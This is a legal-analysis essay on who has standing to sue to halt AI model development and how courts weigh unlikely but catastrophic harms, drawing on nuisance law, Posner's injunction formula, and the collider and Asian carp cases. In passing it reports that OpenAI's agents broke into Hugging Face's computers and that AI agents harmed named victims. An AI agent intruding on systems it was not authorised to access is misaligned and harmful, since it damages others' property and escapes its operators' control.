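A plaintiff can have standing under Article III and still fail the special injury rule. A commuter who loses twenty minutes a day because a trench illegally blocks the road has a real injury, which is enough for Article III, but not a special injury, because every other driver loses the same twenty minutes. A rider who breaks a leg in the trench satisfies both rules.

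State courts' standing rules are often looser than Article III's, so in some states the special-injury rule is the only real hurdle for a private plaintiff suing over a public nuisance. If a company moves a state lawsuit to federal court and then persuades the judge that the plaintiff lacks Article III standing, the judge normally has to send the case back to state court, where the state's standing rules apply, instead of dismissing it.

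### Injury that has not happened yet

Someone who wants to stop the next AI model is complaining about future harm, and the Supreme Court has described in more than one way how likely that harm must be. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications, because they feared it would pick up their conversations with contacts abroad. The court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Theirs was not, because the government would have had to target those contacts, use this particular law, get a special court's approval and succeed in intercepting a conversation that the plaintiffs were part of. Some plaintiffs had paid to fly abroad and talk in person, but the majority said that people cannot create standing by spending money to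 avoid a hypothetical harm.

A case against an unreleased AI model usually assumes that the developer will finish the model, that it will turn out to be dangerous, that the safeguards will fail, and that the resulting harm will reach the plaintiff. If there were five such steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have only about a one-in-three chance.

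A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the court unanimously used a softer test, under which a "substantial risk" of harm can be enough for standing. An anti-abortion group wanted to criticise politicians without facing proceedings under an Ohio law against false campaign statements. The threat was credible because the group had already faced a complaint under the law and planned to make similar statements again. A plaintiff in an AI case who can show past break-ins and a developer's plan to keep releasing similar agents is in a comparable position. The judge in *Hunt* quoted *Clapper*'s stricter wording, so the next plaintiff has good reason to cite *Driehaus*.

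*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) also helps people who want a court order instead of money, because the majority said that a person exposed to a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may seek an injunction against it. The case concerned a credit-reporting company that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to businesses could claim damages for the false flags. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that never materialised.

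### Half a million members and a few cancers

None of these cases sets a minimum risk for standing. The most useful numbers are in Judge Randolph's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. An international treaty had banned most production by 2005, but the EPA allowed another 16.8 million pounds for uses it considered critical. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that this was too much. Its expert expected the additional production to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

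The judges first dismissed the case because each member's annual risk was trivial. By their calculation, even if NRDC's members were immortal, the group might wait about 12,000 years for the first death. They changed their minds after the EPA's own expert explained that a lifetime figure made more sense than an annual one. An industry group put a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 200,000, and the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the expected number of cancers among them was roughly:

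- 500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5, using the industry's figure
- 500,000 ÷ 129,000 = 3.9, using the EPA's figure.

The court concluded that two to four members would get cancer and that this was enough for standing, even though no one could say which members. Each member's risk was tiny, but if the cancers occur independently, the chance that at least one member gets one is about 92 percent using the industry's figure and 98 percent using the EPA's.

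This method works much less well for an AI catastrophe. Suppose a model had the 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in Weil's example, and that the catastrophe would kill everyone. Each NRDC member's risk would be 1 in 500, more than 250 times the EPA's cancer figure, and the expected number of deaths among the members would be 1,000. But either all the members would die or none would, so there would be a 99.8 percent chance that nobody was hurt, no matter how many members the group recruited. A judge who looked at each person's risk would find it large, but a judge who wanted to be confident that somebody would be injured would dismiss the case.

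The plaintiffs would also have to prove the 0.2 percent figure. In the pesticide case, both sides relied on the same model, built by the EPA's expert, but no comparable model exists for AI catastrophes.

Later rulings have made it harder to base standing on a statistical increase in risk. Public Citizen claimed that a weak federal rule on tyre-pressure warnings put its 130,000 members at greater risk of a crash. The D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence on standing, and in 2008 it ruled that the group had none.

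Then, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to infer from an environmental group's large membership that a disputed forestry rule would probably harm some member, and required the group to identify one. The law professor Bradford Mank read the decision as a rejection of probabilistic standing and proposed a "realistic threat" test instead. Mank (2011) revisited whether the pesticide ruling survives and changed his position somewhat. *Summers* concerned people's enjoyment of forests, not their health, so a plaintiff suing over an AI system can still cite the pesticide ruling, but it is a weak basis for a halt order.

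### Residents and people already harmed

An ordinary resident is the weakest plaintiff in federal court, as Hunt's case shows. Hunt tried again in October 2025 with an amended complaint and another request for an injunction, and the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the company answered that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order against it would not prevent them.

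Hunt might have done better in a Hawaii state court. In *Akau v. Olohana Corp.* (1982), a dispute over old public trails to the beach, Hawaii's supreme court relaxed the special-injury rule. The court let members of the public sue over a shared injury if it was real and the case was set up, for example as a class action, to avoid many separate suits.

People whom an AI system has already harmed can easily show an injury, but in federal court that may entitle them only to damages. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a motorist, Adolph Lyons, until he lost consciousness. The Supreme Court held that he could not get an injunction against chokeholds because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. A family whose child died after talking to a chatbot would face the same argument. A current user who is still having dangerous conversations,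 or a parent of one, would be a better plaintiff.

It can be hard to prove that a harm is likely to be repeated, even when the product is in constant use. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) summarises a case in which news publishers complained that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. They sought damages, and an injunction because ChatGPT might reproduce the articles without that information. The judge found that they had standing to seek neither, and thought ChatGPT was unlikely to copy one of their articles because its training data contained so much else.

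### School districts, cities and states

A school district can sue over its own costs, such as hiring extra counsellors or repairing a hacked network. Those costs count as an injury in federal court, and in a nuisance case the district can argue that they differ in kind from the harm to pupils. The district still has to connect those costs to one company's system when pupils use several chatbots.

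A city can also sue over its own losses, but state law may give it a stronger position. In California, city attorneys and county counsel can bring some public nuisance cases in the name of the people of the state, as ten cities and counties did over lead paint. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the attorney general, district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue without showing any injury, so San Francisco's city attorney could bring a claim like the nonprofits' without a dispute about standing.

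State attorneys general have the broadest authority. They can sue as *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"), on behalf of their residents' general well-being. Georgia used this authority in 1907 to get an order against copper smelters just over the border in Tennessee, whose fumes were killing its forests and orchards. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a state must have an interest of its own, such as its residents' health or economic welfare, and cannot sue only to press the claims of a few private people. The harm must affect a substantial part of the population.

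In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court gave the state "special solicitude", meaning it was somewhat less strict about standing, partly because the state was losing coastline that it owned. Courts have given that idea less weight in more recent decisions.

A state that sues in its own courts usually avoids these federal requirements. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the Florida attorney general's office, the Department of Legal Affairs, lacks standing to sue over ChatGPT, though it can still argue that ChatGPT is not a nuisance.

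### The federal government

The federal government can also sue over a public nuisance. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction the government had won against the leaders of the 1894 railway strike, because the strike obstructed the mail and interstate trade. The government could probably also sue to stop an AI agent that disabled air traffic control.

Even the federal government needs an injury to have standing. On April 30, 2025, it sued Hawaii to stop the state from taking fossil fuel companies to court over climate change. Hawaii sued the companies the next day. The *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026) dismissed the federal case with prejudice, so the government cannot file it again. Judge Helen Gillmor found that the government had not claimed any injury from Hawaii's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hawaii Can Sue Energy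 Companies in State Court, Judge Finds* (2026).

The government rarely has trouble showing standing when it enforces a federal statute, because a violation of its own law injures it. With AI, the greater difficulty is finding a statute to enforce and an administration that wants to enforce it.

### Why the nonprofits sued in San Francisco

A nonprofit can establish standing in federal court through injuries to its members, as NRDC did, or through injury to the organisation itself. For about forty years, many groups claimed injury to themselves by arguing that the defendant's conduct had forced them to divert staff and money from other work. They relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a fair-housing group sued a landlord for steering Black renters away from some of its buildings.

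*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) greatly weakened that argument. Anti-abortion doctors and medical associations had challenged the FDA's decisions to ease access to the abortion drug mifepristone. The associations said they had spent money on studies, petitions to the agency and public education. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes. The justices called *Havens* an unusual case, in which the landlord gave false information to the housing group's employees and so directly interfered with its counselling service. An AI safety group that publishes reports and lobbies Congress looks much more like the medical associations.

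In 2023, California's supreme court accepted diverted resources as a basis for standing under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The insurer Aetna had threatened to drop doctors who referred too many patients outside its network. The California Medical Association, which had more than 37,000 members, spent an estimated 200 to 250 staff hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for doctors, speaking to Aetna on their behalf and asking state regulators to step in. Justice Evans (2023), in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, wrote for a unanimous court that these hours counted as lost "money or property", even though the staff were salaried and Aetna's policy had not cost the association any extra wages.

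The court set three conditions:

- The organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute.
- The defendant's conduct must threaten that mission, and the organisation must have spent resources in response.
- Costs of the lawsuit, or of preparing for it, do not count.

The loss can be very small. The UCL also has no separate redressability requirement, one of the obstacles that defeated Hunt. A San Francisco nonprofit does not have to prove that an order against five developers would make the world safe if Chinese companies can keep developing AI, although the judge may consider this limitation later when deciding whether to grant the order.

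In federal court, a group like Public Citizen can base standing on injuries to its members, but probably not on its own campaigning costs. Under the UCL, it can base standing on staff time but not on injuries to its members. This difference largely explains why Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs chose a state court and a UCL claim.

The plaintiffs could still lose on standing. An older group with several kinds of work can more easily show that it had to drop some of that work than a new AI campaign can. Aetna had warned that a lawyer could invent an organisation such as "Californians for Fair Competition", have it campaign briefly and then use it to sue anyone. Evans answered that such a group would have trouble proving a mission separate from its lawsuits. The plaintiffs also need a causal link to each developer. Staff time spent on OpenAI's break-ins would not show that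 Google or SpaceX had harmed them.

The first of the developers' two larger arguments is that *Aetna* relied on *Havens*, which the U.S. Supreme Court has since read narrowly, and on lower-court cases that followed *Havens*. California voters took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law when they tightened the UCL in 2004, so the developers can argue that its meaning should change as federal law does. But a San Francisco trial judge has to follow *Aetna* until the California Supreme Court changes it.

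The developers' second argument is that the UCL should not let a group avoid the special-injury rule in section 3493. The nonprofits can cite *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), in which California's supreme court allowed a UCL claim based on a criminal ban on selling cigarettes to minors, although that ban gave the plaintiff no right to sue. The developers can reply that section 3493 expressly excludes other private suits, rather than merely failing to authorize them, because it lets a private person sue for a special injury "but not otherwise". This looks like their best standing argument.

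### A company whose systems were attacked

Hugging Face would be a much stronger plaintiff than any of these nonprofits. OpenAI's agents entered its computers, and the logs can show how. Interference with its own property is both an ordinary injury and a special one, and an order against OpenAI would stop OpenAI's agents even if other companies' agents continued. Under *Lyons*, Hugging Face would have to show in federal court that another intrusion was likely. Several similar incidents within a few months would help it do so.

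But such a company mainly needs an order keeping agents off its servers, so the plaintiffs with the strongest standing tend to have the weakest reasons to ask a court to halt the AI system. They may also not want to sue, since AI developers can be their customers or suppliers. The San Francisco complaint names several victims of AI agents, but none of them is a plaintiff.

### How standing affected *Musk v. OpenAI*

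Elon Musk gave OpenAI more than $44 million when it was a nonprofit and left in 2018. He later started a rival company, xAI, and sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis, another former member of OpenAI, asked for a four-part preliminary injunction. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four parts in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

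Two of the requests failed entirely for lack of standing. One would have barred OpenAI and Microsoft from sharing board members, but the two people concerned had left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs raised the claim. The plaintiffs argued that a defendant cannot escape a case by voluntarily stopping the conduct at issue. The judge answered that this principle preserves a case that was valid when it began, but cannot make up for the lack of an injury at the start. An AI developer that pauses after being sued therefore has a heavy burden to show that it will not resume, whereas if it pauses before the suit, the plaintiff has to show that it will. OpenAI announced its pause in training after Florida had sued, so even in federal court the heavy burden would fall on OpenAI.

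The other request concerned deals that might enrich OpenAI's directors. A California statute lists who may sue over such deals, including current members, directors, officers and anyone the attorney general grants relator status, which Excelsior's neighbours also used. Musk and Zilis were no longer members, and the attorney general had not answered their request for relator status.

The third request was to stop alleged pressure on investors not to fund competitors. The judge ruled that Musk personally lacked standing to make it, but considered xAI's version of the request and found too little evidence to support it.

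Musk's most important request was for an order to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. The judge accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that a donor could sue, although some commentators thought that Musk had lost this request on standing too. She refused the order because it was a "toss-up" whether the founders' emails had created a charitable trust. She agreed that using public money to fund such a conversion would cause significant and irreparable harm, and offered a quick trial in the autumn of 2025. The trial began on April 27, 2026, according to the AI Law Wiki. OpenAI had already restructured in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions and agreed not to oppose it.

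Establishing standing would be even harder on a plaintiff seeking an emergency halt, because the developer could finish training the model while the lawyers argue about who may sue.

### When everyone is in danger

The special-injury rule requires a plaintiff's injury to differ from everyone else's, so the law might give the least protection against the worst dangers. One identifiable person threatened by an AI model could probably sue, but if the model threatened everybody equally, perhaps nobody could.

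The Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a concrete injury can satisfy Article III even if a great many people share it, and gave mass injuries as an example. In *Hunt*, the court objected that Hunt was no different from other residents, which comes close to applying the special-injury rule in federal court. That objection would be wrong if the danger were a concrete threat to his life. But Hunt had mostly described vague economic and cultural harms, so the ruling is easier to defend than the objection.

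In nuisance law, physical injury to a person is normally different in kind from the public's loss, according to the Restatement's comments. If a hundred riders fall into the trench, each one who breaks a leg has a special injury. A threat of death should count in the same way, although courts developed this rule mainly for people who had already been hurt.

In the older view, the attorney general already sues on the public's behalf. This view has some force, since nine attorneys general had sued OpenAI by mid-October 2026. It also makes sense for someone accountable to voters to decide whether to request an order that would affect millions of people. A private plaintiff could settle in exchange for a donation, and a developer that defeated one resident might then be sued by another. But relying on attorneys general fails if officials support the technology or are afraid of driving an industry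 out of their state.

Legislatures can let people sue without showing a special injury. Before 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Florida still lets any citizen of a county sue in the state's name over certain nuisances, but the law mostly covers buildings and other places, so it is a poor fit for an AI model. Congress similarly lets citizens sue over hazardous waste.

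| Plaintiff | Most promising forum | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resident | A state court with a relaxed special-injury rule, such as Hawaii's | Showing a real injury instead of a general fear |
| Person already harmed | State or federal court, for damages | Showing that the harm is likely to happen to them again |
| School district | State court | Tying its own costs to one company's system |
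| City or county | State court, in the name of the people where the law allows it | Limits on its authority to sue for the public |
| State attorney general | The state's own courts | Proving the nuisance; standing is rarely a problem |
| Federal government | Federal court | Finding a law to enforce, and wanting to enforce it |
| Nonprofit | California state court, under the UCL | Diverted resources for each defendant, and section 3493 |
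| Company that AI agents attacked | State or federal court | Justifying more than an order to protect its own systems |

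## Irreparable harm when a catastrophe is unlikely but very large

Even if a plaintiff clearly has standing, a court may deny an emergency order because the danger is too improbable. Suppose every expert in a case agreed that an AI model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster before the trial ended. Money could not repair that much damage, so the harm would be irreparable. But the *Winter* test requires that irreparable harm be likely, and this disaster almost certainly would not happen. Read literally, that requirement applies no matter how large the disaster would be, so the plaintiff would lose.

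The justices were probably not thinking about rare disasters when they wrote that rule. The lower courts in the sonar case had let a plaintiff with a strong case show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, a standard the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) called "too lenient". Justice Ginsburg noted in dissent that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win, and she did not think the majority had ended that practice.

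A plaintiff could also argue, as the Missouri judges did about the powder mill, that exposure to danger is itself a harm. But every risk, however small, exposes someone to danger, so if exposure always counted as harm, the requirement that harm be "likely" would have no effect.

A 1946 dispute in eastern Kentucky is more helpful to plaintiffs. Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* how a coal company was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, and a railway feared that the mountainside would slide onto its tracks. Each side called about the same number of experts. The trial judge refused an injunction because he thought that some slipping was probable but that a slide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence. The federal appeals court reversed the decision. It accepted that a disaster was unlikely but said that a court of equity (one that can issue injunctions)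 "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

No court could apply those words literally, since the railway risked human life whenever it ran a train. The decision also came 62 years before *Winter*, and it concerned ground in Kentucky that was probably going to move. It supports considering how severe the harm would be, but it gives no guidance on how a judge should treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm.

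### Posner's formula

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago known for applying economics to law, had a method for weighing the odds against the stakes. It comes from a dispute over surgical staplers. A manufacturer had cut off its American distributor, and the distributor won a preliminary injunction. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld it. He reasoned that a judge who has to decide before trial will sometimes be wrong, and should therefore choose whichever decision has the lower expected cost of error. The judge should grant the injunction if

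P × H_p > (1 − P) × H_d

where:

- P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, which would make it a mistake to refuse the injunction now.
- H_p is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses.
- 1 − P is the probability that the plaintiff will lose at trial, which would make it a mistake to grant the injunction.
- H_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

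Harm to people outside the lawsuit also counts, and the judge can add it to either side. In an AI case, harm to the possible victims of a disaster would go into H_p, and harm to customers who lose a useful product into H_d.

The stapler case involved a fairly definite commercial loss. To use the formula for a catastrophe, H_p has to become an expected loss, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens before judgment multiplied by its cost. Take the model from the opening example, and suppose the plaintiff has a 20 percent chance of winning at trial:

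1. H_p is 1/10,000 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion.
2. P × H_p is 0.2 × $1 billion, or $200 million.
3. The other side is 0.8 × H_d, so the judge should grant the order if H_d is less than $200 million ÷ 0.8, or $250 million.

The formula therefore lets a judge act to stop a disaster that has only a one in 10,000 chance of happening, provided that stopping it is cheap enough. But if the chance is one in a million, H_p is only $10 million, and the limit on the cost of stopping it falls to $2.5 million. Halting a large AI developer for a few months would cost more than that.

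Nobody can measure whether the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 or one in a million, and the size of the loss is just as uncertain. Johnson shows how much this matters by redoing a calculation from Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe*, about a particle collider on Long Island. Posner valued the collider's research at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He put the chance that it would destroy the Earth at one in a million over ten years and the loss at $500 trillion, after discounting. That made the expected loss from disaster $500 million and left the project with a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the value of the research to $3 billion and cut the loss from disaster to $180 trillion, which seemed no less reasonable, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

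Posner valued each human life at $50,000, because people will pay very little to avoid a tiny risk of death. He multiplied that by six billion people and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which gave $600 trillion before discounting. Johnson objected that a death is equally bad however improbable it was beforehand. At $5 million per life, a more common figure, the loss would be $30 quadrillion without counting future generations.

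The next table applies these estimates to the AI example, with P still at 0.2. It shows the highest cost to the defendant at which an order would still be justified.

| Chance of disaster before judgment | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $600 trillion | Loss of $30 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $250 million | $15 billion | $750 billion |
| 1 in a million | $2.5 million | $150 million | $7.5 billion |

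The largest limit is 300,000 times the smallest. With a range that wide, a lawyer could justify or defeat almost any order by choosing the numbers. Judge Luther Swygert made a similar complaint in his dissent in the stapler case. He thought nobody could ever put numbers on P, H_p or H_d, and pointed out that the majority had not tried. Posner had conceded that judges usually cannot quantify them, and offered the formula as a summary of the usual test, not a replacement for it.

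A judge can still usefully work backwards to find the chance of disaster that would justify an order. Suppose a halt would cost a developer $1 billion. With a $10 trillion disaster and a P of 0.2, the order is worth granting only if the chance of disaster before judgment is more than 1 in 2,500. The judge then has to decide only whether the evidence puts the chance above or below that threshold. Posner recommended a version of this method in his book, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It still involves guesswork, but it forces a plaintiff to say roughly how dangerous the model would have to be to justify the order.

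### Nuisances that have not happened yet

P in the formula is the chance of winning the whole case, so it also depends on what the plaintiff must prove at trial. For an anticipatory nuisance, many states require near certainty. Alabama and Georgia have codified the traditional rule that the consequences must be "not merely possible but to a reasonable degree certain". New Mexico's "highly probable" standard is only slightly easier to meet.

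This can turn the calculation against a plaintiff. If state law requires near certainty of harm and the estimated chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the plaintiff is very unlikely to win at trial. If P, the plaintiff's chance of winning, is 0.001 instead of 0.2, the limit in the first example falls from $250 million to about $1 million.

The traditional rule makes sense for the disputes that produced it. If neighbours object to a planned funeral home or pig farm, the judge can let the owner build it and close it later if it proves unbearable. In the meantime, the neighbours endure some unpleasant months. But the rule is a poor one for a danger that could be catastrophic the first time it occurs.

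Johnson gives some other reasons why courts rarely forbid a risk. In most injunction cases the facts are fairly clear and the parties disagree about the law, which judges are good at resolving, but a future injury is itself uncertain. People also seldom know in advance who is going to hurt them, and if they do, the police or a regulator can usually deal with it. The exceptions tend to rest on statutes, such as those that let a judge grant a protective order against domestic violence before anyone has been injured. Suits against AI developers are unusual because the plaintiff knows whom to sue and often has no regulator to call.

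Some courts have been more flexible. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a toxic-waste dump above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste. Experts had testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals escape, and the court thought a substantial injury was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought a smaller probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. Posner expressed the same idea as a formula. It would suit plaintiffs in AI cases very well, but in *Wilsonville* it was only Ryan's view.

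### Bacteria, plutonium and black holes

Federal judges have heard several requests to stop scientific projects because of a small chance that they would cause a disaster. Three of these cases depended mostly on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), University of California scientists wanted to spray a field with bacteria they had engineered to protect potato plants from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, had approved the experiment on the advice of its expert committee. Critics feared that the bacteria might spread and displace natural bacteria that help raindrops form. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld an injunction against the experiment because the NIH had hardly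 considered whether the bacteria would spread, but it lifted a broader ban on approving other experiments of the same kind.

The court treated the inadequate study as the irreparable injury, since studying the risks of releasing bacteria is of little use after the release. It did not find that a disaster was likely, and none followed when scientists carried out the experiment in 1987. Plaintiffs would have more trouble arguing today that inadequate study is itself an irreparable injury, because the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) that a violation of NEPA does not by itself entitle anyone to an injunction.

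In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), the plaintiffs tried to stop NASA from launching Cassini, a probe to Saturn that carried 72 pounds of plutonium dioxide to generate electricity. They feared that an accident would scatter the plutonium and cause cancer. Cassini had to swing past the Earth in 1999 to gain speed, and NASA estimated the chance that it would fall into the atmosphere then at less than one in a million. Critics such as the physicist Michio Kaku thought NASA was too optimistic. A federal judge in Hawaii refused to stop the launch, essentially because NASA had studied the danger and the plaintiffs were unlikely to show that the study was inadequate. Cassini launched in October 1997 and passed the Earth safely in 1999.

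The most extreme claim came in March 2008, when Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva from starting. Gillmor (2008), in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, lists three ways they thought it might destroy the Earth: it could create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert all other matter into its own kind; a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet; or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, that would set off a runaway reaction. The government relied on a safety review by CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, which had found no basis for concern. Three physicists, Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson, also submitted a brief. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Amicus Brief Summary* (2009) describes a later brief, for physicists who objected that the plaintiffs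 had misread their earlier submission as support.

Judge Helen Gillmor did not have to decide who was right about black holes, because NEPA did not apply to the project. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* explains that it was not a "major federal action", since the United States had paid $531 million towards a machine that cost $5.84 billion and had no vote in running it. The plaintiffs also lost on appeal. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) held that Wagner lacked standing because he had shown only a speculative fear, not a "credible threat of harm". The judges added that an order against the American agencies would not stop CERN, which was not properly before the court.

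Suits in Europe also failed. According to Johnson, a Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe. This is consistent with the physicists' view that there was no danger, but also with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, since something that unlikely would almost certainly not have happened.

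These cases offer little guidance on how likely a catastrophe must be to justify an injunction. The judges in the bacteria and Cassini cases reviewed how well an agency had studied the risks, and the collider case ended before the court weighed the evidence. An AI company that trains a model with its own money usually has no duty under NEPA to study the risks first, so a plaintiff could not ask for the order granted in the bacteria case, which paused the experiment until the risks were studied.

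### The carp at the edge of Lake Michigan

A dispute over carp is a better precedent, because it was a public nuisance case and the judges did consider the size of the harm. Bighead and silver carp escaped from American fish farms in about 1970 and spread up the Mississippi, eating the small organisms that other species depend on. By 1999 they made up 97 percent of the river's biomass, according to evidence in the case. Canals around Chicago connect the river system to Lake Michigan. Michigan and four other states sued the Army Corps of Engineers and a Chicago water authority, which run the canals, and asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the carp out of the Great Lakes.

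The main dispute was how close the fish were. In 2009 the Corps had put the leading edge of the invasion about 60 miles from the lake. Searchers had found only two carp in the Chicago canals, one of them dead. But David Lodge, a biologist working for the Corps, had found carp DNA in water samples from beyond the electric barriers that were supposed to stop them. The evidence was hard to interpret because DNA can come from a dead or distant fish. ELR's *Michigan v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2010) reports that the trial judge refused the injunction in December 2010 after several days of hearings, finding too little prospect of success or of irreparable harm.

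On appeal, Wood (2011) wrote in *State of Michigan v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* that the trial judge had required proof "too close to certainty". The appeals court applied *Winter*, including the rule that irreparable harm must be likely. But it gave the states the benefit of the doubt because the possible damage was so great and nobody could remove the carp once they had settled in. It also noted that the Corps itself used DNA tests to decide where to look for carp, and reasoned that a court should not ignore a method that was good enough for the agency.

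That reasoning would help a plaintiff who wanted to use an AI developer's own safety tests, because a company that relies on a test to decide whether to release its models would have trouble convincing a judge that the test is worthless.

Wood also described the threat that nuisance law requires much more loosely than the state statutes do. Courts have called it immediate, significant or real, and Wood saw no meaningful difference between these words. An old treatise cited in the opinion would allow an injunction when the risk is "greater than a reasonable man would incur". A reasonable person tolerates only a much smaller chance of a large loss than of a small one, so this wording lets a court consider the size of the harm as well as its probability.

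The states still lost. They had compared the cost of their order with the entire cost of an invasion, but the court held that they could count only the risk that the order would remove before the case ended. This turned out to be small:

- The states wanted to close two sets of locks, but fish could slip through small gaps unless workers also installed watertight barriers, which would make flooding harder to control.
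- New screens over the sluice gates might not have been ready before the trial.
- The Corps had identified 18 other places where carp could enter the Great Lakes, and the order would have done nothing about those.

But the order would have disrupted shipping and flood control and slowed emergency boats. State and federal agencies were also working hard to stop the fish, and the judges thought an injunction would get in their way. The judges said they might reconsider if the agencies stopped trying. Turtle Talk's *Federal Court Dismisses without Prejudice Asian Carp Suit against US Army Corps* reports that the trial judge later dismissed the suit because federal law required the Corps to keep the waterway open, and told the states to ask Congress to change the law.

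The rule about counting only the risk removed seriously weakens the case for an order halting one AI company. In the first example, H_p was $1 billion because the order was assumed to remove the whole danger. If competitors would build a similar model anyway, so that the order removed only a tenth of the danger, H_p would be $100 million and the limit $25 million. The San Francisco nonprofits have a better answer to this problem than Florida does because they are suing five developers at once. However, AI developers cannot yet point to anything like the large number of officials who were working to stop the carp.

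### Judging the experts instead of the science

Johnson wrote about the collider partly because no judge had ruled on whether it was safe. Before *Winter*, some courts would grant a preliminary injunction if the plaintiff raised "serious questions" and the hardships tipped sharply in the plaintiff's favour. When the alleged harm is the end of the world, the hardships tip about as sharply as they can, so the outcome depended on whether the questions were serious. A judge could not check the physics, and could not rely much on the experts, because almost everyone who understood the subject either wanted the collider to run or was afraid that it would kill them.

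The normal rules for scientific testimony were also of little use. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether other people can test a theory and whether scientists generally accept it. Nobody could test the black hole theory without turning on the collider, and general acceptance is weaker evidence when the plaintiff claims that the whole profession has misjudged a risk.

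Johnson's solution is for judges to examine the people who say that something is safe, since courts have long experience of deciding whom to trust. A judge would look at four possible sources of error:

1. **Defective theory.** The science behind the safety argument may be too new or changing too fast to rely on.
2. **Faulty work.** The scientists may have miscalculated or started from bad data.
3. **Credulity and neglect.** Honest people may have persuaded one another to ignore a warning.
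4. **Bias and influence.** The people assessing the risk may gain from finding that it is small.

The safety argument for CERN's collider changed twice. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. Two years later, new theories suggested that CERN's might. Physicists then said that any black holes would evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned that too, and in 2008 they produced a third argument based on observations of dense stars. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on black hole safety had a connection to CERN. Johnson thought disaster very unlikely, but wanted the risk investigated by a judge who could question witnesses and demand documents.

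This approach suits AI better than physics in some ways. Outsiders can test a model for dangerous abilities without causing a disaster, and a judge can understand an internal email in which an engineer asks for more time. The fourth category also works differently. CERN's scientists said their machine was safe, and they had a motive to say so. AI executives have the same motive, but several have warned that their products could be catastrophic. A judge would normally give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's interest, although a company might also exaggerate the danger to make its technology sound powerful.

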